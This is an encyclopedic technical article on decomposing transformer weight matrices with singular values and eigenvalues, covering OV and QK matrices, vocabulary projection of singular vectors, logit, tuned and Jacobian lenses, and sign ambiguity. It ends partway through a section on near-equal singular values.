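# Singular value and eigenvalue analysis of transformer weights

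## What are singular values and vectors of a transformer's weights?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost all current language models. Its weights, which are fixed after training, are large matrices of numbers, and running the model on a text mostly means multiplying vectors by those matrices. Singular value and eigenvalue analysis breaks each matrix into a sum of simple pieces, each of which responds to one direction in the model's internal space and produces another. Researchers then try to work out what those directions represent. The technique is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their answers, and its main attraction is that it needs no input text.

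### The matrices

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and an embedding matrix turns each token into a vector of length $d$. The model then keeps one running vector per token position, and each layer computes something from that vector and adds the result to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. After the last layer, the unembedding $W_U$, a matrix with one row per vocabulary token, turns the residual stream into one score (a logit) per token. A higher logit makes that token a more likely continuation.

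GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model on which researchers did most of the early work, uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes a current open-weight model with a separate matrix for each. With $d = 6656$ and a vocabulary of 202,048 tokens, each matrix has about 1.34 billion entries.

The analysis looks for meaningful directions in the residual stream because the individual coordinates have no particular meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, together with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged.

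Each layer has an attention part and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) part. Attention moves information between token positions. It consists of several heads that work in parallel, and each head has four thin matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$. The head's output at position $i$ comes about in three steps:

1. $W_V$ compresses the residual stream $x_j$ at every earlier or current position $j$ into a short vector, often of 64 or 128 numbers. That length is the head dimension.
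2. The head averages these short vectors, using weights $A_{ij}$ that say how strongly position $i$ attends to position $j$.
3. $W_O$ expands the average back to length $d$, and the head adds it to the residual stream at position $i$.

Written as one formula, the output is $\sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$. The two thin matrices only ever act one after the other, so one can multiply them into a single $d \times d$ matrix, the OV matrix $W_O W_V$, which turns what the head reads at a token into what it writes. The attention weights come from the other two thin matrices. The score between positions $i$ and $j$ is $x_i^T W_Q^T W_K\, x_j$, up to a constant, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one. The product $W_Q^T W_K$ is the QK matrix. (Models with rotary position embeddings insert a rotation between its two factors that depends on the distance between the tokens.)

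This separates which positions a head attends to from what information it moves. Once the attention weights are fixed, the rest of the head's computation is linear, which is why linear algebra is so useful for analyzing heads.

In its original form, the MLP computes $W_{out}\, f(W_{in}\, x)$ at each position separately. The input matrix $W_{in}$ maps the residual stream to a longer list of numbers, called neurons, typically four per residual dimension. The nonlinear function $f$ transforms each number, and the output matrix $W_{out}$ maps the result back to the residual stream. Because $f$ comes between the two matrices, an analyst can't multiply them into one and has to decompose each separately.

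Most current models use a gated version, which goes back to Shazeer's *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) and has three matrices where the original has two:

$$W_{down}\,\big(\mathrm{Swish}(W_{gate}\,x)\odot W_{up}\,x\big)$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and Swish is a smooth function that is close to zero for very negative inputs and close to the input itself for large positive ones. The PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen families adopted this design, known as SwiGLU, according to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026), and Meta uses it too, with 19,968 neurons per layer. Each layer therefore has two reading matrices to analyze. $W_{up}$ alone doesn't show how much a direction affects the layer's output, because the gate can multiply whatever that direction picks up by nearly zero.

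Some models also have many more matrices to analyze. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a model with 36 MLP layers. Each contains 128 experts, and a router selects four of them per token. The model therefore has 4,608 experts in total, compared with 24 MLPs in GPT-2 medium.

Normalisation complicates the analysis of all these matrices. Before each layer reads the residual stream, the model rescales it to a standard size and multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant. Elhage and colleagues show that everything except the rescaling can be folded into the neighbouring weights. The rescaling multiplies the vector at each position by a single number, which changes its length but not its direction. Folding changes the matrix, so a decomposition done before folding will differ from one done after.

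### Read, scale, write

The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix $M$, square or not, as a sum

$$M = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^T + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^T + \dots + \sigma_r u_r v_r^T .$$

The $v_i$ are vectors of length one at right angles to each other, and so are the $u_i$. The numbers $\sigma_i$, the singular values, are positive and in descending order. Their number $r$ is the rank of the matrix, and the list of singular values is its spectrum, which may also include zeros beyond the rank. Applied to an input $x$, each term does the same small job:

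$$M x = \sum_i \sigma_i\, (v_i \cdot x)\, u_i .$$

The SVD term $\sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$ measures how much of $x$ lies along $v_i$, multiplies that amount by $\sigma_i$, and outputs the result along $u_i$. So $v_i$ is a read direction and $u_i$ is a write direction. An MLP neuron also has a read direction (its row of $W_{in}$) and a write direction (its column of $W_{out}$), but it applies a nonlinearity $f$ between them. Different neurons' directions can also overlap, whereas the SVD's read directions are orthogonal to each other, as are its write directions.

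A two-by-two matrix is small enough to do by hand. Take

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0\\ 4 & 5\end{pmatrix}, \qquad M^T M = \begin{pmatrix} 25 & 20\\ 20 & 25\end{pmatrix}.$$

The read directions of $M$ are the eigenvectors of $M^T M$, the directions which that matrix only stretches, and the stretching factors are the squares of the singular values. Here $M^T M$ multiplies $(1,1)$ by 45 and $(1,-1)$ by 5. That gives $\sigma_1 = \sqrt{45} \approx 6.71$ and $\sigma_2 = \sqrt 5 \approx 2.24$, with read directions $v_1 = (1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $v_2 = (1,-1)/\sqrt2$. Applying $M$ to each read direction and dividing by the singular value gives the write directions, $u_1 = (1,3)/\sqrt{10}$ and $u_2 = (3,-1)/\sqrt{10}$. Multiplied out, the two terms are

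$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 1.5\\ 4.5 & 4.5\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & -1.5\\ -0.5 & 0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

For $x = (1,0)$, the first term gives $(1.5, 4.5)$ and the second gives $(1.5, -0.5)$. Their sum is $Mx = (3,4)$.

Dropping the second term leaves a rank-one matrix that is still fairly close to $M$. The squared entries of the dropped part sum to 5, against 50 for the whole matrix, so the first term accounts for 90 per cent of the total. By the Eckart–Young theorem, no rank-one matrix is closer to $M$. More generally, the first $k$ terms of the SVD give the best rank-$k$ approximation for any $k$, whether the error is the sum of the squared differences between entries or the largest difference in output over inputs of length one.

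The theorem is the usual reason for looking at the top singular vectors first. But "best" assumes that inputs are equally likely to point in every direction, and real residual stream vectors are far from evenly spread. A term with a huge singular value has no effect if no text produces a vector along its read direction, and a term with a small singular value can matter a lot if the model uses its read direction constantly. The SVD of a weight matrix contains no information about how often the model uses each direction.

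### Why a head's matrix has low rank

GPT-2 medium has $d = 1024$ and a head dimension of 64. A head's OV matrix therefore has about a million entries, but its rank is at most 64, because $W_V$ maps the input to 64 numbers and $W_O$ can only output combinations of its own 64 columns. So the matrix ignores at least 960 dimensions of its input, and its outputs span at most 64 dimensions.

A head's maximum rank, as a share of the residual stream's dimensions, has fallen from about 6 per cent in GPT-2 medium to about 2 per cent in the newer gpt-oss and Muse Glimmer models. The gpt-oss models have a residual stream of 2880 dimensions, according to OpenAI, but their head dimension is still 64. Muse Glimmer has a head dimension of 128 and a residual stream of 6656 dimensions.

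Heads in newer models are also less independent of each other. In grouped-query attention, several heads share the same key and value matrices, which saves memory when the model runs. Muse Glimmer has 32 query heads per layer but only 2 sets of key and value matrices, so 16 heads share each $W_V$. Their OV matrices differ because each head has its own $W_O$, but all 16 read from the same 128-dimensional subspace. Some similarity between their read directions therefore comes from the architecture and is weak evidence of what the heads do.

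Meta also lists gated attention among the model's features, so an input-dependent factor scales the output of attention. If the gate applies one factor to a whole head, it only rescales the head's OV matrix. If it scales each of the 128 channels separately before $W_O$, the OV matrix changes with the input, and the SVD of $W_O W_V$ describes only the case where all the gates are equal.

Low rank makes the computation cheap. One could multiply $W_O$ and $W_V$ together and run a standard SVD on the big product, but that wastes nearly all of the effort on zeros. The source code in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/FactoredMatrix.py* (2025), from an open-source interpretability library, avoids ever forming the product:

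1. Decompose each thin factor separately, $W_O = U_A S_A V_A^T$ and $W_V = U_B S_B V_B^T$.
2. Multiply the inner parts into a small matrix $S_A V_A^T U_B S_B$, which is 64 by 64 in GPT-2, and decompose that as $U_m S V_m^T$.
3. The singular values of the OV matrix are those in $S$. Its write directions are the columns of $U_A U_m$ and its read directions are the columns of $V_B V_m$.

This method is exact because the columns of $U_A$ and $V_B$ are perpendicular and have length one, and multiplying by the small orthogonal matrices from step 2 preserves both properties. The amount of computation grows with $d$ times the square of the head dimension, compared with $d^3$ for the direct method. For a Muse Glimmer head, this reduces the computation by a factor of roughly $(6656/128)^2$, or 2,700.

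### Singular values and eigenvalues

An eigenvector of a square matrix $M$ is a direction $v$ that $M$ maps to a multiple of itself, $Mv = \lambda v$, and the multiple $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue. Singular values measure how much a matrix scales its input regardless of the output's direction, but eigenvalues compare the output with the input, so both must be in the same space. The OV matrix meets this condition because it reads from the residual stream and writes back to it. $W_{in}$ does not, because its output has one entry per neuron.

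Two small examples show how far apart the answers can be. The matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

sends the second axis to the first and the first axis to zero. Its singular values are 1 and 0, with the second axis as the read direction and the first as the write direction. Both of its eigenvalues are 0. A head with this kind of OV matrix would take one property of a token and write a different one, which is a perfectly useful thing for a head to do, and somebody who looked only at the eigenvalues would conclude that nothing was happening.

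Singular values alone do not distinguish the identity, which leaves every vector unchanged, from minus the identity, which flips every vector. Both matrices have singular values that are all 1, but the eigenvalues of the identity are all $1$ and those of minus the identity are all $-1$. In the SVD of minus the identity, the sign appears in the singular vectors, because each $u_i$ points opposite to its $v_i$. A real head has too low a rank to be minus the identity, but it can behave that way within its own 64-dimensional subspace. Elhage and colleagues report heads with large negative eigenvalues that attend mostly to the current token, and suggest that these heads may delete information from the residual stream. Large positive eigenvalues suggest copying and are the basis of a copying score for heads.

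The sum of a matrix's eigenvalues equals $\sum_i \sigma_i\,(u_i \cdot v_i)$, so each singular term contributes to the sum only to the extent that its write and read directions align. The matrix worked out by hand above has eigenvalues 3 and 5, which add up to 8, and its two singular terms contribute 6 and 2. For a symmetric matrix, the singular values are the absolute values of the eigenvalues, which is probably why people confuse the two. sparse-plex's textbook page *Matrix Factorizations* equates a matrix's largest singular value with its spectral radius, the size of its largest eigenvalue. That is false in general, since the first example above has a largest singular value of 1 and a spectral radius of 0.

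Eigenvalues can also be complex numbers, and eigenvectors need not be at right angles, so one cannot simply add up their separate effects. However, eigenvalues take even less computation, because the nonzero eigenvalues of $W_O W_V$ are the same as those of $W_V W_O$, which for a GPT-2 head is only 64 by 64.

### Where the method came from

Elhage and colleagues studied models with at most two layers and no MLPs. They multiplied the weights out into tables that relate tokens to tokens, summarised the tables with eigenvalues, and wrote that they might learn much more from the right matrix decomposition. Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, extended the reading of weights as tokens to all the parameters of a full model, mainly GPT-2 medium. They use row vectors, so they write the OV matrix as $W_V W_O$, and its read and write directions are swapped.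 They also split each head's matrices into rank-one pieces by pairing each column of one thin factor with the matching row of the other. These pieces depend on the head's internal coordinates and may overlap, unlike the terms of an SVD, which depend only on the product and never overlap. Later in 2022, Beren Millidge and Sid Black, at the AI company Conjecture, applied the SVD to GPT-2's OV and MLP matrices and translated the singular vectors into lists of tokens, many of which looked like coherent topics.

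Researchers hope to study a model's weights much as programmers use static analysis to check source code without executing it. Studying a model through its activations, the internal values it produces on actual text, requires choosing the text first, and Dar and colleagues object that the findings may not hold for other inputs. The weights are finite and the same for every input, and one can examine them without running the model. Millidge and Black suggested that a scan of the weights might one day serve as a first check for harmful behaviour, before anyone ran the model. They also made clear that one can learn from the weights which transformations a model could apply, but not which ones it will apply to a given sentence.

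## How is a weight direction turned into a list of tokens?

A singular vector is a list of $d$ numbers with no labels. To guess what it represents, researchers compare it with the model's own vector for every token in the vocabulary and look at which tokens score highest. This is vocabulary projection. For a write direction $u$ it goes as follows:

1. Multiply $u$ by the unembedding to get $s = W_U u$. The entry $s_t$ is the dot product of $u$ with the row of token $t$.
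2. Sort the tokens by score.
3. Read the top ten to fifty tokens, and the bottom ones too. Flipping the signs of $u_i$ and $v_i$ together leaves the SVD unchanged, so it is arbitrary which end comes out on top.

If a layer adds a little of $u$ to the residual stream and no later layer reacts to it, the scores $s$ give the change in each logit, apart from the effect of the final normalisation. The operation comes from the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020 to decode GPT-2's residual stream partway through the model (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, 2023). Vocabulary projection applies the same multiplication to a weight direction.

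Every direction, even a random one, produces a list of tokens. Millidge and Black therefore also ran the procedure on random Gaussian matrices. They found no recognisable topics, so sorting alone doesn't create the topics they saw in GPT-2.

A list of twenty tokens shows about 0.04 per cent of GPT-2's vocabulary. The right length for the list depends on the tokenizer. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (Elhelo and Geva, 2024) mostly uses the top 10 tokens for models with vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens, but the top 25 for Llama 3.1, which has about 130,000, because a larger vocabulary has more tokens for the same concept.

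### Dot product, cosine and gain

Consider a model with a two-dimensional residual stream and four tokens. The direction is $u = (0.6, 0.8)$, which has length one.

| Token | Row of $W_U$ | Dot product | Cosine | Dot product after subtracting the mean row | Dot product with gain (1, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fire | (2, 1) | 2.00 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 1.60 |
| flame | (1.8, 1.2) | 2.04 | 0.94 | 0.53 | 1.56 |
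| the | (0, 3) | 2.40 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 1.20 |
| ice | (−2, 1) | −0.40 | −0.18 | −1.91 | −0.80 |

The dot product ranks "the" first, mainly because its row is longer than the others. Cosine similarity divides each score by the length of the row (and of $u$, which is one here) and ranks "flame" first. The dot product is the right choice for predicting which logits will rise most. Cosine similarity can be more helpful for naming a topic, since it stops a few long rows from appearing in every list.

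Elhelo and Geva point out that when listing the token pairs a head connects, the top scores favour tokens with long embeddings. They prefer to select the tokens whose vectors the head enlarges most relative to their original length. In GPT-2 XL, the average overlap between the two selections was only 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The selections differ partly because of embedding length and partly because their method also prevents a few input tokens from filling the whole list.

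Some analysts first centre $W_U$ by subtracting its mean row from every row. In the example the mean row is $(0.45, 1.55)$ and its dot product with $u$ is 1.51, so every score falls by 1.51 and the order stays the same. The model's predictions don't change, because adding the same constant to every logit doesn't affect the softmax output. But centring changes the cosines to 0.59 for "the", 0.38 for "flame" and 0.30 for "fire", which puts "the" back in first place. A cosine ranking is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the analyst centred the matrix.

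The last column of the table concerns the gain, the learned constant for each coordinate in the final normalisation. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) gives the form used in many current models as $N(z) = \Gamma z / r(z)$, where $\Gamma$ is a diagonal matrix of gains and $r(z)$ is the overall size of $z$. Dividing by $r(z)$ scales all the logits equally, so only $\Gamma$ can reorder them. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) folds $\Gamma$ into the unembedding, so that each token gets an "effective readout vector" and the scores become $W_U \Gamma u$. With gains of 1 and 0.5, the toy direction's top token is "fire", which means that three reasonable settings have each given a different top token.

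Normalisation divides an update by $r(z)$, which changes only its magnitude, and applies a gain, which can also change its direction because it stretches some coordinates more than others. Dar and colleagues leave out normalisation when they project weights, on the grounds that it changes only the magnitude. Their better argument is that projecting GPT-2's weights without it worked well. They did apply normalisation to residual stream vectors, where it made the lists easier to interpret. Folding in the gain takes only one multiplication per coordinate, so there is little reason to skip it for write directions. A read direction needs a different gain, the one in front of its own layer, which can be folded into the weights before the SVD.

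### Embedding or unembedding?

The unembedding matrix $W_U$ is the right one for turning write directions into tokens because the model also takes the dot product of these directions with the rows of $W_U$. Whatever a layer writes stays in the residual stream until the unembedding, unless later layers cancel it.

A read direction $v$ acts on what is already in the stream. Near the start of the model, that is mostly the current token's embedding, $e_t$, taken from the embedding matrix. The score $v \cdot e_t$ there measures how strongly token $t$ would excite the direction.

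After the first few attention layers, the raw embedding may no longer approximate the residual stream well. Some analysts therefore pass every embedding through the first MLP before taking the dot products, a variant that Elhelo and Geva credit to Gould and colleagues. If the analyst ignores the first attention layer, this gives each token a revised vector that can be computed once, without any input text. The step matters most in models such as GPT-2, whose embedding and unembedding are tied (the same matrix). A token's vector is then used both to represent the token as input and to detect it as output, and the first MLP is the earliest point where the model can convert from one to the other.

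If a model ties its embedding and unembedding matrices, either one gives the same list of tokens, unless one of them is combined with the first MLP or a gain. If the matrices are separate, the lists can be quite different. Suppose a head turns countries into their capitals. The embedding should show countries for the head's read direction, and the unembedding should show capitals for its write direction. Using the unembedding for the read direction would compare it with vectors used to predict a country name as the next token, and training doesn't force these to resemble the vectors that represent a country as input. Elhelo and Geva use the embedding for the read side and the unembedding for the write side, as Elhage and colleagues suggested.

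The read directions in middle and late layers are harder to turn into tokens, because neither the embedding matrix nor the unembedding matrix describes what the residual stream contains there. Much of the stream is the output of earlier layers, which may not resemble a token prediction.

### Transpose or pseudo-inverse?

Dar and colleagues start from the assumption that residual stream vectors make sense as scores over the vocabulary at every layer. If so, one can rewrite every dot product in the model as a dot product between lists of token scores. Let $W_U^{+}$ be the pseudo-inverse of $W_U$, for which $W_U^{+} W_U$ is the identity as long as $W_U$ has rank $d$. Then, for a read direction $v$ and any residual stream vector $x$,

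$$v \cdot x \;=\; v^T W_U^{+} W_U\, x \;=\; \big((W_U^{+})^T v\big) \cdot \big(W_U x\big).$$

The second factor on the right is $x$ as a list of token scores. The first must therefore be the translation of $v$, since it says how much each token's score contributes to the response. The same substitution works for whole matrices:

| Piece of the model | Exact projection | Projection in practice |
|---|---|---|
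| Write direction $u$ | $W_U u$ | $W_U u$ |
| Read direction $v$ | $(W_U^{+})^T v$ | $W_U v$ |
| OV matrix $M$ | $W_U M W_U^{+}$ | $W_U M W_U^T$ |
| QK matrix $Q$ | $(W_U^{+})^T Q\, W_U^{+}$ | $W_U Q\, W_U^T$ |

The last two rows give tables that relate every token to every other token. In the right-hand column, Dar and colleagues replace the pseudo-inverse with the transpose, even though it isn't an exact inverse, because people only read the top of the list. To test this, they drew 300 random vectors, translated them in pairs, set all but the top 1,000 entries of each translation to zero, and checked how well the dot products of the truncated translations matched those of the original vectors. For GPT-2 medium, the score was 0.83 with the transpose and 0.10 with the pseudo-inverse.

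The SVD of the unembedding suggests why. Write $W_U = \sum_i \sigma_i\, p_i q_i^T$, where the $q_i$ are directions in the residual stream and the $p_i$ are patterns over the vocabulary. The two translations are

$$W_U v = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(q_i \cdot v)\, p_i, \qquad (W_U^{+})^T v = \sum_i \tfrac{1}{\sigma_i}\,(q_i \cdot v)\, p_i .$$

The transpose emphasises the patterns along which tokens differ most, while the pseudo-inverse emphasises those along which they hardly differ. The pseudo-inverse probably spreads the information thinly over thousands of tokens, so the top of the list captures little of it. For much longer lists the pseudo-inverse does better than the transpose, as it eventually must, because it is exact when the list includes the whole vocabulary.

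Dar and colleagues used the pseudo-inverse when no person had to read the result. They converted residual stream vectors from GPT-2 medium to token scores, then converted those scores to residual stream vectors for a smaller GPT-2, whose last layers they had trained to classify film reviews. Three of eleven attempts reached roughly 70 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This weakly supports the idea that the vocabulary is a common coordinate system for different models.

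A comparison of BERT models, which fill in missing words, gives stronger evidence. The models had the same architecture but different random starting weights. After projection to the vocabulary, layers in one model matched layers at the same depth in another, while without projection the matching looked random. In a third test, Dar and colleagues ran GPT-2 medium on 60 film reviews and compared the top 100 tokens of the most active weight vectors with those of the residual stream vector at the layer's output. The overlap was larger than with the top tokens of a randomly picked vector. So the lists are related to what the model computes, but none of these tests shows that a particular list describes a direction correctly.

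Dar and colleagues offer a simpler intuition for using the transpose, in which $v$ is a detector and we record its response to every token's embedding. If the embedding and unembedding matrices are tied, these responses are exactly $W_U v$. On this view the transpose isn't an approximation, but the list only describes the detector's response to raw embeddings.

### The causal inner product

Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch raised a more basic objection to cosines in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (2023). The model's predictions depend on dot products between residual stream vectors and unembedding rows. Multiplying all the rows by an invertible matrix, and the final residual stream by that matrix's inverse transpose, leaves the predictions the same but can change the rows' lengths and the angles between them. So the output probabilities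 don't determine which of two rows is longer or whether they are perpendicular, and a cosine with a row depends on the coordinates that training happened to produce.

They propose replacing the ordinary dot product between two such vectors with

$$\langle a, b \rangle_C = a^T\, \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\, b,$$

where $\gamma$ is the unembedding row of a token drawn at random from the vocabulary. They call it the causal inner product, since its purpose is to make two concepts perpendicular if one can change either without changing the other, such as the language of a word and its grammatical gender. Dividing by the covariance undoes the stretching, so the result doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates.

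This changes nothing for a write direction, because its dot product with an unembedding row is already the quantity that the model computes. The same is true of a read direction and an input embedding. The problem arises when comparing a read direction with an unembedding row, since both are detectors and the model never multiplies them together. The causal inner product is the natural choice for that comparison, and it is Dar and colleagues' exact projection in another form. Their pseudo-inverse gives the read direction the scores $W_U (W_U^T W_U)^{-1} v$, and if the rows have mean zero, $W_U^T W_U$ is the covariance times the vocabulary size. The theoretically sound comparison therefore has the practical weakness that Dar and colleagues measured, and its first twenty tokens may be very uninformative.

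### From words back to directions

One can also run the translation in reverse to search the weights for a concept. Millidge and Black built a program that does this for GPT-2. It converts words supplied by the user into a vector in the residual stream, then returns the singular vectors whose cosine similarity with that vector exceeds 0.15. A search using words about fire found a fire direction in an attention head in layer 22. It also found directions for ice and rain, which had strongly negative cosine similarities with the query.

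Millidge and Black tested the translation by using the top tokens of a singular vector as the query, which would ideally return the original vector. The cosine between the rebuilt vector and the original was only about 0.5, so just a quarter of the rebuilt vector's squared length lay along the original. A cosine of 0.5 is still far above chance, since two random directions in GPT-2 medium's 1,024 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.03, positive or negative. Millidge and Black weren't sure why so much was lost, but part of the explanation must be that the list leaves out nearly all the tokens, as well as the scores of those it keeps.

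They also found that the pseudo-inverse of the unembedding converted words to directions significantly better than the embedding matrix did. Their task differs from that of Dar and colleagues, which may explain why the results appear to be opposite. Dar and colleagues truncated a long list of scores, and the pseudo-inverse does badly when the list is truncated. A search starts with a short list, but its tokens' embeddings share a component with those of every other token. Summing the embeddings also sums this shared component, whereas the pseudo-inverse, $(W_U^T W_U)^{-1} W_U^T$, shrinks the directions along which the rows of $W_U$ are largest overall.

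Dar and colleagues deal with the shared part more directly. In a similar search, they averaged the embeddings of words such as "cm", "kg" and "inches" and ranked MLP output vectors by their dot product with the average. Subtracting the mean embedding first improved the results. This subtraction can change the ranking in a search because one query is compared with many directions, and the mean embedding has a different dot product with each. It left the order unchanged in the toy example because many tokens were compared with one direction, so every score moved by the same amount.

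### Common tokens, glitch tokens and blind spots

Millidge and Black found that the first singular vector of a matrix usually has no topic. One end of its token list tends to contain the most common tokens, such as "the", "and" and punctuation, while the other end tends to contain the rarest. For one head in layer 22, the rare end included the fragments "GoldMagikarp" and "Skydragon". Researchers later identified tokens like these as glitch tokens, which are in the vocabulary but hardly appear in the training text and can make a model behave strangely. Another glitch token, "BuyableInstoreAndOnline", appears in a list by Dar and colleagues that otherwise consists largely of phrases like "on behalf" and "with regards".

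Rare tokens probably cluster because training repeatedly lowers their scores for the same kinds of residual stream vector. Each step raises the score of the token that came next and lowers the scores of the rest. Rare tokens almost never come next, so their scores are nearly always among those lowered, and their rows end up pointing in similar directions. A list of glitch tokens is therefore weak evidence that a head has anything to do with them. The direction more likely separates common tokens from rare ones.

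Some directions hardly affect the logits. If $u$ lies mostly along the $q_i$ with the smallest singular values of the unembedding, all the scores in $W_U u$ are small. The small part of $u$ along the other $q_i$ then decides the order, so the top twenty tokens describe a minor part of the direction. Cosine, which divides the scores by the row lengths, doesn't reveal this problem unless one compares the list with lists for other directions. A simple safeguard is to report the length of $W_U u$ next to the tokens and compare it with the lengths for other directions.

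Such directions can still be important. In *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (2024), Nicola Cancedda split the residual stream into bands in this way and found that signals in the band with the smallest singular values cause attention sinks. These are tokens, such as the first one in a text, that receive a lot of attention regardless of their meaning. Removing sizable parts of the spectrum did little harm to the model's predictions as long as the sinks kept working. A head that writes into this band could be essential to the model even if its token list looks like noise.

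### Correcting for the layer

All of these lists use the coordinates of the model's first or last layer, but the layers in between can use different ones. The residual connection favors coordinates similar to those of the last layer, because anything a layer writes passes straight to the output by default, though later layers can also learn to read an intermediate format and convert it.

Belrose and colleagues found evidence of such drift in Pythia 12B, a 2023 open model. The further apart two layers were, the less similar the patterns of variation in their residual streams, even after excluding two outlier dimensions that dominated the rest. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the logit lens often returned the input token in more than half the layers, instead of a plausible next word. The logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2, the model used in most of the early work on singular vectors.

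The tuned lens corrects the logit lens by learning a matrix $A_\ell$ and an offset $b_\ell$ for each layer $\ell$ and decoding $A_\ell x + b_\ell$ instead of $x$. Training on about 66 million tokens of text adjusts the matrix and offset to bring the decoded probabilities as close as possible to the model's final prediction. The tuned lens came much closer to the model's output than the logit lens did, and the matrix and offset trained for one layer usually worked on neighbouring layers too.

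For a write direction $u$, the corrected scores are $W_U \Gamma A_\ell u$. They don't include the tuned lens's offset, because it is the same whether or not the layer writes $u$. Some of the tuned lens's advantage on activations must come from that offset, which corrects a constant bias toward certain tokens. Its results on activations therefore overstate how much it would improve token lists for weights.

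The tuned lens is also biased toward the model's final output. Because it learns to match that output, it can decode it from a layer that is still computing something else. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, warns that the learned maps may therefore hide intermediate steps. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) observed this bias on questions that require an unspoken intermediate answer. The tuned lens tended to show the final output instead of that answer, and they found it less useful than the plain logit lens for inspecting such steps.

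Gurnee and colleagues measure the map from an intermediate layer to the last one instead of training it. Their Jacobian lens asks how a small change to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ alters the final residual stream, at the same position and all later ones. For one text, the answer to first order is a matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian. Averaging over positions and 1,000 prompts gives a single $d \times d$ matrix $J_\ell$ for each layer. The corresponding scores for a write direction are

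$$s = W_U\, \Gamma J_\ell\, u,$$

and setting $J_\ell$ to the identity gives back the ordinary projection. The uncorrected list covers only the direct path from the layer to the output, while this one includes what later layers typically do with the direction. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, analyse it as a linear estimate of the model's expected future outputs, so a token can score highly because the model might say it several words later.

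In Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the two lenses agree closely in the last several layers and differ in earlier ones. The Jacobian lens produces readable tokens at depths where the logit lens doesn't, but in roughly the first third of the model it too returns mostly noise. This could mean that early layers contain little that can be put into words, or that averaging over many contexts is too crude there. Either way, an unreadable list from an early layer is weak evidence that the direction has no function.

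*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) uses the Jacobian lens to turn directions into lists of tokens in two ways, and the task is the same for a singular vector. The first method ranks tokens by their dot product with the direction and reports both ends of the ranking. The second finds a few token vectors whose weighted sum, with no negative weights, is close to the direction. Gurnee and colleagues note that the second method tends to give a less repetitive list. A ranking might contain "fire", "fires" and "Fire", but once a sum includes "fire", adding the other two does little to improve the approximation.

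These corrections lose some of the appeal of weight analysis because both lenses need text, though only once per model, and their lists depend on which text the analyst chose. Both also still describe directions with single tokens, which leaves out idioms, positions in a sentence and any concept without a token of its own. Gurnee and colleagues measured this limit in activations. They recorded Sonnet 4.5's internal vectors for a set of concepts and approximated each with 16 token vectors from the lens, which captured a median of 6 to 7 per cent of the variance. They also swapped one concept for another to change the item named in the model's output. Swapping the approximated part succeeded in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for the remainder scaled to the same size. Tokens may therefore describe the part of a direction that matters for the model's output, but they do not reveal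 what most of the direction does.

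## Which parts of the decomposition are arbitrary?

A list of tokens computed from a direction can describe the model only if the direction itself does. Part of an SVD program's output depends on the order of its arithmetic, and part depends on which weights training happened to reach, out of the many sets that compute the same function.

### Sign

Because $(-u_i)(-v_i)^T = u_i v_i^T$, the labels "positive" and "negative" on the two ends of a token list are arbitrary. If the words at one end of a write direction are about fire and those at the other end are about ice, "fire direction" and "ice direction" are equally correct names for it.

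The pairing of the read side with the write side is fixed. Suppose countries are at one end of $v_i$ and capitals are at the same end of $u_i$. Flipping the signs of both vectors moves both groups to the opposite end, but an input along the countries end still produces an output along the capitals end. Flipping only one vector would give a different matrix. Flipping both also preserves the sign of $u_i \cdot v_i$, so it can't turn a term that copies into one that deletes.

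*Resolving the Sign Ambiguity in the Singular Value Decomposition* (Bro, Acar and Kolda, 2007) gives examples of arbitrary signs in practice. Two standard MATLAB routines returned opposite signs for the first three pairs of singular vectors of the same small matrix. The first singular vector of a table of drinking and health statistics was entirely negative, even though every number in the table was positive.

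Their remedy is to point each vector the same way as most of the data. For a write direction $u$ and the columns $x_j$ of the matrix, they compute

$$S = \sum_j \mathrm{sign}(u \cdot x_j)\,(u \cdot x_j)^2$$

and flip $u$ if $S$ is negative. They do the same for $v$ with the rows of the matrix. If the two sums disagree about whether to flip the pair, the one with the larger absolute value decides. When the sums are close to zero, the data point about equally in both directions and the sign stays arbitrary.

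This sign rule works less well for weights. The dot product of $u$ with column $j$ of the matrix is $\sigma$ times the $j$-th coordinate of $v$. The rule therefore checks whether the positive or the negative coordinates of $v$ hold more of its squared length. Because individual residual stream coordinates have no meaning, this makes the signs reproducible but not informative. A more useful version would replace the columns with token embeddings, so that the positive end of $v$ is the one that responds more strongly to the vocabulary. It should subtract the mean embedding first, because otherwise the component that all tokens share will probably decide most of the signs.

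### Near-equal singular values

Suppose that two terms have the same singular value $\sigma$. Their sum is $\sigma(u_1 v_1^T + u_2 v_2^T)$, and it doesn't change if we rotate both pairs by the same angle $\theta$:

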